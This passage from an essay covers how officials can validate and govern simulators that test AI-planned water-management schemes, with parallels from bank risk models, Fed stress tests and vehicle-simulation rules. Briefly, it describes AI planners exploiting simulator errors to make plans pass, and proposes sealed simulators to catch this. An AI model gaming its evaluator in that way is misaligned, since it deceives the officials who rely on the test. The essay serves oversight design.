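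Suppose that in past dry years the farmers received less water, pumped more from their wells and saw the river fall. One explanation is that pumping takes water from the river. Another is that the drought caused all three changes and the wells draw on groundwater separate from the river. Both explanations fit the record and predict a low river in the next dry year. Only the first predicts that the river would also fall if officials cut deliveries in an ordinary year and the farmers pumped more. More years of the same kind of data would not show which explanation is right, unless something other than drought reduced deliveries in some of them.

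Officials can create a difference in water deliveries themselves by choosing 20 of 40 similar irrigation districts by lot and giving each one unit less water than usual for a season. Drought cannot explain a difference in pumping between the two groups, because officials chose the districts by lot. If the districts with the cut pump 0.8 units more on average than the others, farmers replace about 80 percent of the water they lose. Hydrologists can then use test wells and river gauges to estimate how much of the pumped water comes from the river.

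If pumping varies between districts with a standard deviation of about half a unit, a trial of this size gives a wide 95 percent range for how much of each lost unit the farmers replace, from roughly 0.5 to 1.1. If half the pumped water comes from the river, the plan works only if they replace no more than 0.4. The whole range lies above that limit, so the trial is still precise enough to reject the plan. Officials can't afford a trial for every equation, so they should use trials for the assumptions most likely to change the verdict.

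The trial also has to resemble the plan. Farmers are unlikely to drill expensive new wells to get through one season, but they may drill them if they expect the cuts to last ten years. A one-season trial could therefore underestimate pumping under a ten-year plan. Groundwater can take years to respond, and a trial in an ordinary season would not show how farmers behave in a long drought.

Parker calls evidence from a different setting an indirect test. For example, scientists can test a model of how radioactive material would spread from a nuclear reactor without waiting for a breach, by checking its predictions for other materials released in other places. But if the land around the reactor is hillier than the test sites, a good result may be weak support for the model. For an irreversible step such as flooding a valley, an indirect test may be the only kind officials can get.

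### Plans known to be bad

Officials can also test the simulator by running plans they know would fail and counting how many pass. Some can be plans that failed in similar basins. Hydrologists can create others by adding a fault to a sound plan, such as a release schedule that drains a reservoir before the dry season. The reason for believing a plan is bad must come from outside the simulator.

Let p be the chance that the simulator passes a bad plan. If the plans are independent examples, the chance that it catches all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which such a perfect result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

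(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of 30 bad plans passes, the upper bound on their pass rate is about 10 percent. With 300 plans, it is 1 percent. If one of the 300 passes, it rises to about 1.6 percent.

The bound applies only to flaws like those that people planted. Three hundred versions of the same badly timed release are close to one test repeated 300 times. More seriously, people can plant only flaws they know about, while the simulator is most needed for those that nobody has thought of. Suppose that 80 percent of the flaws in the planner's real plans resemble the planted ones, and the simulator misses 1 percent of these. The other 20 percent involve unfamiliar mechanisms, and it misses 60 percent of them. Its overall miss rate is

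0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 60% = 12.8%

so an official who relied on the 1 percent figure would be badly misled.

Officials can make the planted flaws more representative by collecting mistakes the planner has made, including those experts caught before any simulation. They can also ask people from other basins, who have not seen the simulator, to invent failures. Both methods widen the range of flaws, but neither ensures that it includes the planner's next mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, describe a view among safety engineers that testing can reach only a fraction of the situations a learned system may face and so can't provide strong assurance by itself.

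The builder must not see the bad plans in advance. If the simulator misses some and the builder repairs it, officials need fresh plans for the next test, just as half of a historical record stops being a test after repeated use. Officials also need plans known to be sound, because a useless simulator that rejects everything would still catch all 300 bad plans.

### The validation record

Officials who are told only that a simulator was "validated" cannot tell which of these tests it passed or whether the tests bear on their decision. A written record should include both. For the river-basin simulator, after the trial led its builders to add the wells, the record might contain the following entries.

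| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Range of use | Comparing plans that cut farm deliveries by up to 10 units a year; not for flood control, larger cuts or droughts longer than eight years |
| Data used | River gauges from 1970 to 2015 for calibration; unpublished district logs for testing; the builder may have read reports on every drought before 2025 |
| Tests failed | Forecast ranges too narrow in the dry season of 2025; 4 of the first 100 bad plans passed, all involving groundwater; the builder then revised the well equations |
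| Who ran them | A university team chose and ran the bad-plan tests; the builder ran the historical comparison |

The description of the range of use should also include the simulator's version and how people chose the plans it was tested on. If the tests used only plans by engineers, an official should know this before relying on the simulator to judge plans an AI has selected from thousands.

Listing the sources of data is not enough. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) uses an example from research on microbes to argue that adequacy for a purpose can be a poor standard when the people who produce data are not the people who use them. Well records may have this problem. An agency that collects them to issue permits may not care whether a farmer reports the exact amount pumped, and a modeller who later uses them may not know the figures are rough.

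Failed tests may be the most useful part of a validation record and the easiest to leave out. Oreskes and her co-authors quote a guide in which the first step of validation was to develop "a strategy for demonstrating [regulatory] compliance", which assumes the result before the test begins. They recommend neutral terms such as good, fair and poor. A repaired failure still belongs in the record, because it shows where the simulator was weak and which later tests would be worth repeating.

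For each test, the record should show who chose it, who ran it and whether the builder knew the answers. A historical comparison run by the builder alone can still help to find mistakes, but it deserves less weight than the same comparison run by someone with no reason to want the simulator to pass. If the planner later proposes cutting deliveries by 15 units, the record above does not cover that plan, and officials should treat the simulator as untested for it, however well it did with a cut of 10.

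## Who should own, audit and pay for the simulator

Whoever owns a simulator can influence which tests it undergoes and which failures reach the validation record. Suppose a company supplies the planner for the river basin and earns a fee if officials adopt the plan. The company would gain from a lenient simulator, even if nobody there set out to build one. Banks and car makers have a similar conflict of interest, because regulators judge them partly with models that the companies build themselves.

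### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Under the international Basel I rules, a loan to a risky company required as much capital as a loan to a safe one. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks choose between a standard approach and their own models. A bank that uses its own model estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year, and the regulators' formula turns that estimate into a capital requirement.

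For a two-and-a-half-year company loan that would lose 45 percent of its value in a default, the formula requires about €9.20 of capital per €100 lent if the default probability is 2 percent, and about €7.40 if it is 1 percent. A bank that estimates 1 percent when the true figure is 2 percent holds about a fifth less capital than it should. Banks usually regard capital as more expensive than borrowed money, so the mistake is profitable until the losses arrive.

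In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) use records of individual loans in Germany to study how banks responded to the new rules, and conclude that banks systematically underreported risk. An earlier working paper by Behn and colleagues found that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below actual default rates.

The reform came just before the financial crisis, so even honest modellers could have been too optimistic. But the underreporting was greater at banks that gained more from it, which is hard to explain by bad luck alone. It happened even though supervisors had to approve a bank's models before the bank could use them for this purpose, so officials should not expect an audit alone to solve the problem. Large banks also benefited at the expense of smaller ones. If officials let every supplier test plans in its own simulator, the suppliers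 that can afford an elaborate one may gain a similar advantage, whatever the quality of their plans.

After the crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international rules, limited what banks can save this way. Under its 2017 reforms, a bank's risk-weighted assets, which determine its capital requirement, can't fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard approach would give. The committee's timetable phases in this floor by 2028. The standard approach typically requires €8 of capital per €100 lent to a company without a credit rating, so the floor for a bank with only such loans is €5.80. The bank in the example holds €7.40, so the floor would not affect it, even though it estimated only half the true default rate. A floor limits how much anyone can gain from a lenient model but doesn't correct smaller errors.

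Officials could put a similar limit on the water savings they accept from a supplier's simulator. A crude public formula might assume that farmers pump a unit of groundwater for every unit they lose and that half of the pumped water comes out of the river, so a cut of 10 units a year saves 5. If the supplier's simulator may raise that figure by at most 40 percent, officials would credit the plan with no more than 7 units a year, or 70 over ten years. The plan would fall short of the 80 units the cities need, even if the simulator showed 100. But the limit works here only because the formula's author knew about the farmers' wells.

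### The Federal Reserve's own models

The Federal Reserve (Fed), the US central bank, runs an annual stress test of large banks. It uses its own models to estimate what each bank would earn and lose in a hypothetical severe recession, then uses the result to set part of the bank's capital requirement. The Fed's *2026 Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) applies to firms with at least $100 billion in assets. Fed staff write the models' equations, using data the banks supply about their loans.

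For years the Fed kept many of those equations secret. Bank groups sued in 2024, arguing that the secrecy violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how US agencies make rules (Mondaq, *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*). In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models and take comments on them.

One argument for publishing is fairness. A bank that has to raise billions of dollars because of a calculation can't easily challenge it without seeing it. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained that the test had no meaningful appeals process, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). Publication should also expose mistakes. American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* reports that Fed governor Stephen Miran supported it because the test had never faced the scrutiny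 outsiders would bring.

Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against the proposal, expects banks to use the published models to look safer than they are. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he predicts that they will buy assets whose risks the models underestimate, adjust their balance sheets for the test, and take out temporary hedges that they could not maintain in a real crisis. If many banks buy the same assets, an error in one model becomes a danger to the whole financial system. He also fears that banks will neglect their own risk models and produce a "model monoculture".

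Barr's most interesting objection is that the comments could create a "one-way ratchet", in which banks report only the errors that raise their capital requirements. Suppose a model contains ten errors of $1 billion each, five that overstate a bank's losses and five that understate them. The errors cancel, so the total is right. The bank reports the five that overstate its losses, and the Fed corrects them. Every correction is valid, but the model now understates the bank's losses by $5 billion.

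River-basin officials might have less trouble getting errors reported, because the people who read a river model want different things. If farmers keep quiet about an equation that wrongly favours them, a city or a group defending the wetland has a reason to find it, whereas banks have no equally well-organised opponents. Officials could pay an independent group to look for the errors that no commenter wants to report.

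Some of a model's cautious assumptions also make up for things it leaves out. The Fed's test ignores contagion, the way one bank's troubles spread to others, and Barr argues that harsher assumptions elsewhere should compensate. Removing such an assumption because it looks unrealistic may make the overall result worse. Barr estimates that three revised groups of models would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this, but Barr doubts the offset will last, because the new revenue model relies on estimates from the banks. Even a supervisor's own simulator can be lenient if the party being tested supplies its inputs.

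Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. It will take public comments on its scenarios every year and on any significant changes to its models. Bao (2026), writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, adds that the Fed will start averaging each bank's two latest results in 2028, so that the average uses only models the public has commented on. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. The Federal Reserve (2026) has frozen the banks' stress-test requirements until 2027.

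Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the think tank Better Markets, would stop using the test to set capital requirements. Bao reports that Appel wants supervisors to use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banks would then have less reason to tune their balance sheets to it. River plans differ because officials eventually have to approve or reject them.

### Whether a planner should see its simulator

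Tuning is a greater danger with AI planners than with banks. A bank has to buy and sell real assets to exploit an error in the Fed's model, while an AI planner can try thousands of plans overnight and, as in the Doom experiment, may find the simulator's errors without looking for them. But publishing the simulator's equations is also more valuable, because a farmer who reads them may point out that they leave out the wells.

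Keeping two simulators, one open and one sealed, is more practical than showing a single simulator to the public and hiding it from the planner. A planner with internet access can find anything public, and later planners may train on it. The planner can practise on the open simulator, which anyone may criticise. Its plan must then pass in the sealed one, whose code outside hydrologists inspect under a duty of confidentiality. If a plan saves 95 units in the open simulator and 60 in the sealed one, officials know to look for an error that the planner has exploited.

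The two simulators must differ in ways that matter, or the gap won't appear. The sealed one also becomes less secret with each use, because the planner can learn something about it from every verdict. Officials could replace it regularly and publish the old version, much as examiners publish last year's papers. Anyone who lost out under the old version could then check how officials reached their decision. New simulators would cost money, but Barr's point about timing favours starting with one sealed, because officials can publish it later but can't make people or a planner forget it once it is published.

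A supplier whose plan fails still deserves to know why. Officials can show it the month the reservoir ran dry and the events that caused it, without handing over the simulator's equations. This explanation reveals something about how the simulator works, so officials should test the revised plan on scenarios the supplier has not seen.

### Simulations built by car makers

A car maker that wants to sell a vehicle with an automated driving system, which drives without a human, can't stage every dangerous situation on real roads, so it builds a simulation. The manufacturer does this expensive work and knows its own vehicle best, but the authority that approves the vehicle judges whether the simulation is credible enough to count as evidence.

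International rules now include this arrangement. A forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted a regulation on driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must operate audited safety management systems, and their virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria, UN News (2026) reports. Manufacturers must also present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

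The forum also considered a companion Global Technical Regulation. Under the proposal, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers would have to combine virtual tests with track and road tests, and monitor their vehicles after sale. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each country would implement the text through its own rules. Autonomous Vehicle International expected the regulation adopted in June to take effect about a month later, although countries normally have six months to object to new UN vehicle regulations. Guidance on how to judge a simulation was still in draft, with submission planned for September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

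The European Union has had rules of this kind since 2022. Its Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 divides the credibility of a simulation into five properties: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces data, whether its data and algorithms are correct, how much training its users need, and whether it suits the conditions the vehicle will drive in. The manufacturer must document the simulation's assumptions and limits, the origin of its data, and the experience of the people who built and used it. It must also show how it verified the code and how the simulation's results compare with physical tests.

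Suppose engineers stage 30 emergency stops in front of a dummy pedestrian, each once in the simulation and once on a dry track. The simulated car stops on average 2.0 metres short of the dummy and the real one 1.4 metres short, so the simulation overstates the margin by 0.6 metres. If the simulation then shows the car stopping 0.5 metres short of a cyclist in a situation that wasn't tested on the track, the authority should suspect that the real car would hit the cyclist. The error could be larger on a wet road, and dry-track tests would not reveal this. A manufacturer that picks all the comparison tests may pick those its simulation handles well, so the authority needs to choose some itself.

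For river plans, officials can copy the credibility assessment, but they have less reason to let the planner's supplier build the simulator. A car maker knows more about its brakes than any authority does, but a river plan depends on rainfall, wells and farmers, which local hydrologists probably know better than a software supplier does. There is also no test track for a thirty-year plan. The nearest equivalent is a trial in a few irrigation districts, which can take years.

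### AI audit laws

In 2026, Illinois passed the first US law to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit covers the developer's compliance with the act and its internal controls for compliance.

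The act does not appear to require anyone to validate a simulator. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the act's duties, which include publishing a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, reporting before the release of new models and reporting serious incidents, but it does not mention simulators. If a developer's framework relied on a simulator to assess such a risk, the auditor might examine how the developer used it. But according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which is different from checking whether a simulator correctly predicts that farmers will pump groundwater. The audit duty applies to the companies that develop the most capable models, so a water agency that uses one to plan its reservoirs would not have to commission an audit.

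Some of the law's provisions would still be useful in a contract for a simulator. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The developer must also keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. But no state body has an explicit right to see that full report, according to DLA Piper (2026). Officials who buy a simulator should insist on a right to see it, because otherwise they may never see the failed tests. DLA Piper adds that members of Congress have circulated a draft bill, the "Great American AI Act", and that independent audits are also under consideration at the federal level.

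### Four ways to own a simulator

Officials who want to test AI plans for a river basin could choose among four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who has the expertise | Who bears the cost | Who gains from leniency | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's supplier builds it and an auditor checks it | The supplier knows its software; local knowledge may be thin | The supplier, which passes the cost on in its price | The supplier, and an auditor that wants to keep the supplier's business | The supplier, if the contract makes it liable |
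| A public agency builds it | Agency staff and contractors, if the agency can recruit them | Taxpayers, or suppliers through fees | The agency, if it wants a plan approved or wrote the plan itself | The agency, in court and before the legislature |
| Everyone shares one public model | Anyone who contributes | Whoever agrees to fund it | Users who benefit from a particular equation | Possibly nobody, unless officials appoint a maintainer |
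| Several builders compete | Staff at several firms, who may have read the same papers | The buyer, once for each simulator | A builder that hopes for other work from the supplier | Each builder for its own simulator |

The first arrangement is the cheapest for officials and the closest to the one that failed in German banking. Its weakness is that the supplier hires and pays the auditor. Suppose an auditor earns €1 million a year from a supplier and expects five more years of work. Reporting a serious flaw could cost it €5 million. Staying silent would cost it money only if the plan fails and somebody traces the failure to the audit. If the auditor sees a 5 percent chance of having to pay €20 million in damages, silence has an expected cost of €1 million. Officials can change this incentive by choosing the auditor themselves and paying it with money they collect from the supplier. The supplier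 can then no longer dismiss an auditor who finds a flaw.

A public agency has less to gain from passing a supplier's plan, as long as planning and testing stay separate. They didn't on the Colorado River, where the Bureau of Reclamation ended up testing its own plan with its own simulator. An agency also has to keep up with planners that may submit a new kind of plan every month. It could use AI systems to write much of the simulator's code and have its staff work on measurements and on the mechanisms that determine whether a plan passes.

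A shared model lets people with opposing interests argue over the same equations, as the states do with the Colorado River's common simulator. If a model costs €5 million a year and is worth €1 million to each of 20 users, its total benefit is four times its cost, but no single user would fund it alone. A compulsory charge of €250,000 each would cover the cost. Officials should also name an organisation to maintain the model and take formal responsibility for its use in a particular decision. Otherwise, a farmer harmed by that decision will find only a list of volunteers, with no one accountable. Because the planner can also see a public model, officials would want an additional test that is kept hidden from the planner.

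Competition costs the most and may be less useful than it seems. Builders tend to make the same mistakes, so five simulators might cost five times as much as one and still be worth less than two independent ones. Officials would probably do better to use two builders and spend the rest of the money on well surveys for one of them.

An agency that tests plans should charge for every submission, because charging only for approved plans would give it a reason to approve more of them. Charging for every submission also discourages a supplier from submitting one plan after another until one is wrongly approved. At €50,000 a test, 100 attempts would cost €5 million. A small irrigation district with only one plan to test might need a discount on its first submission.

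Errors in a thirty-year plan may come to light long after the supplier has gone out of business. Officials could require insurance that would still pay for certain kinds of damage. With its own money at stake, the insurer would have reason to examine the simulator before setting a price, and officials could treat a very high price as a warning that the insurer distrusts the test. Insurers may refuse to cover the largest losses, such as those from a city running out of water. A public authority would have to carry that risk, so it should own the simulator that tests for it. For smaller plans that officials can reverse after a season, a supplier's simulator may be good enough if it has a floor and an auditor whom the supplier can't dismiss.
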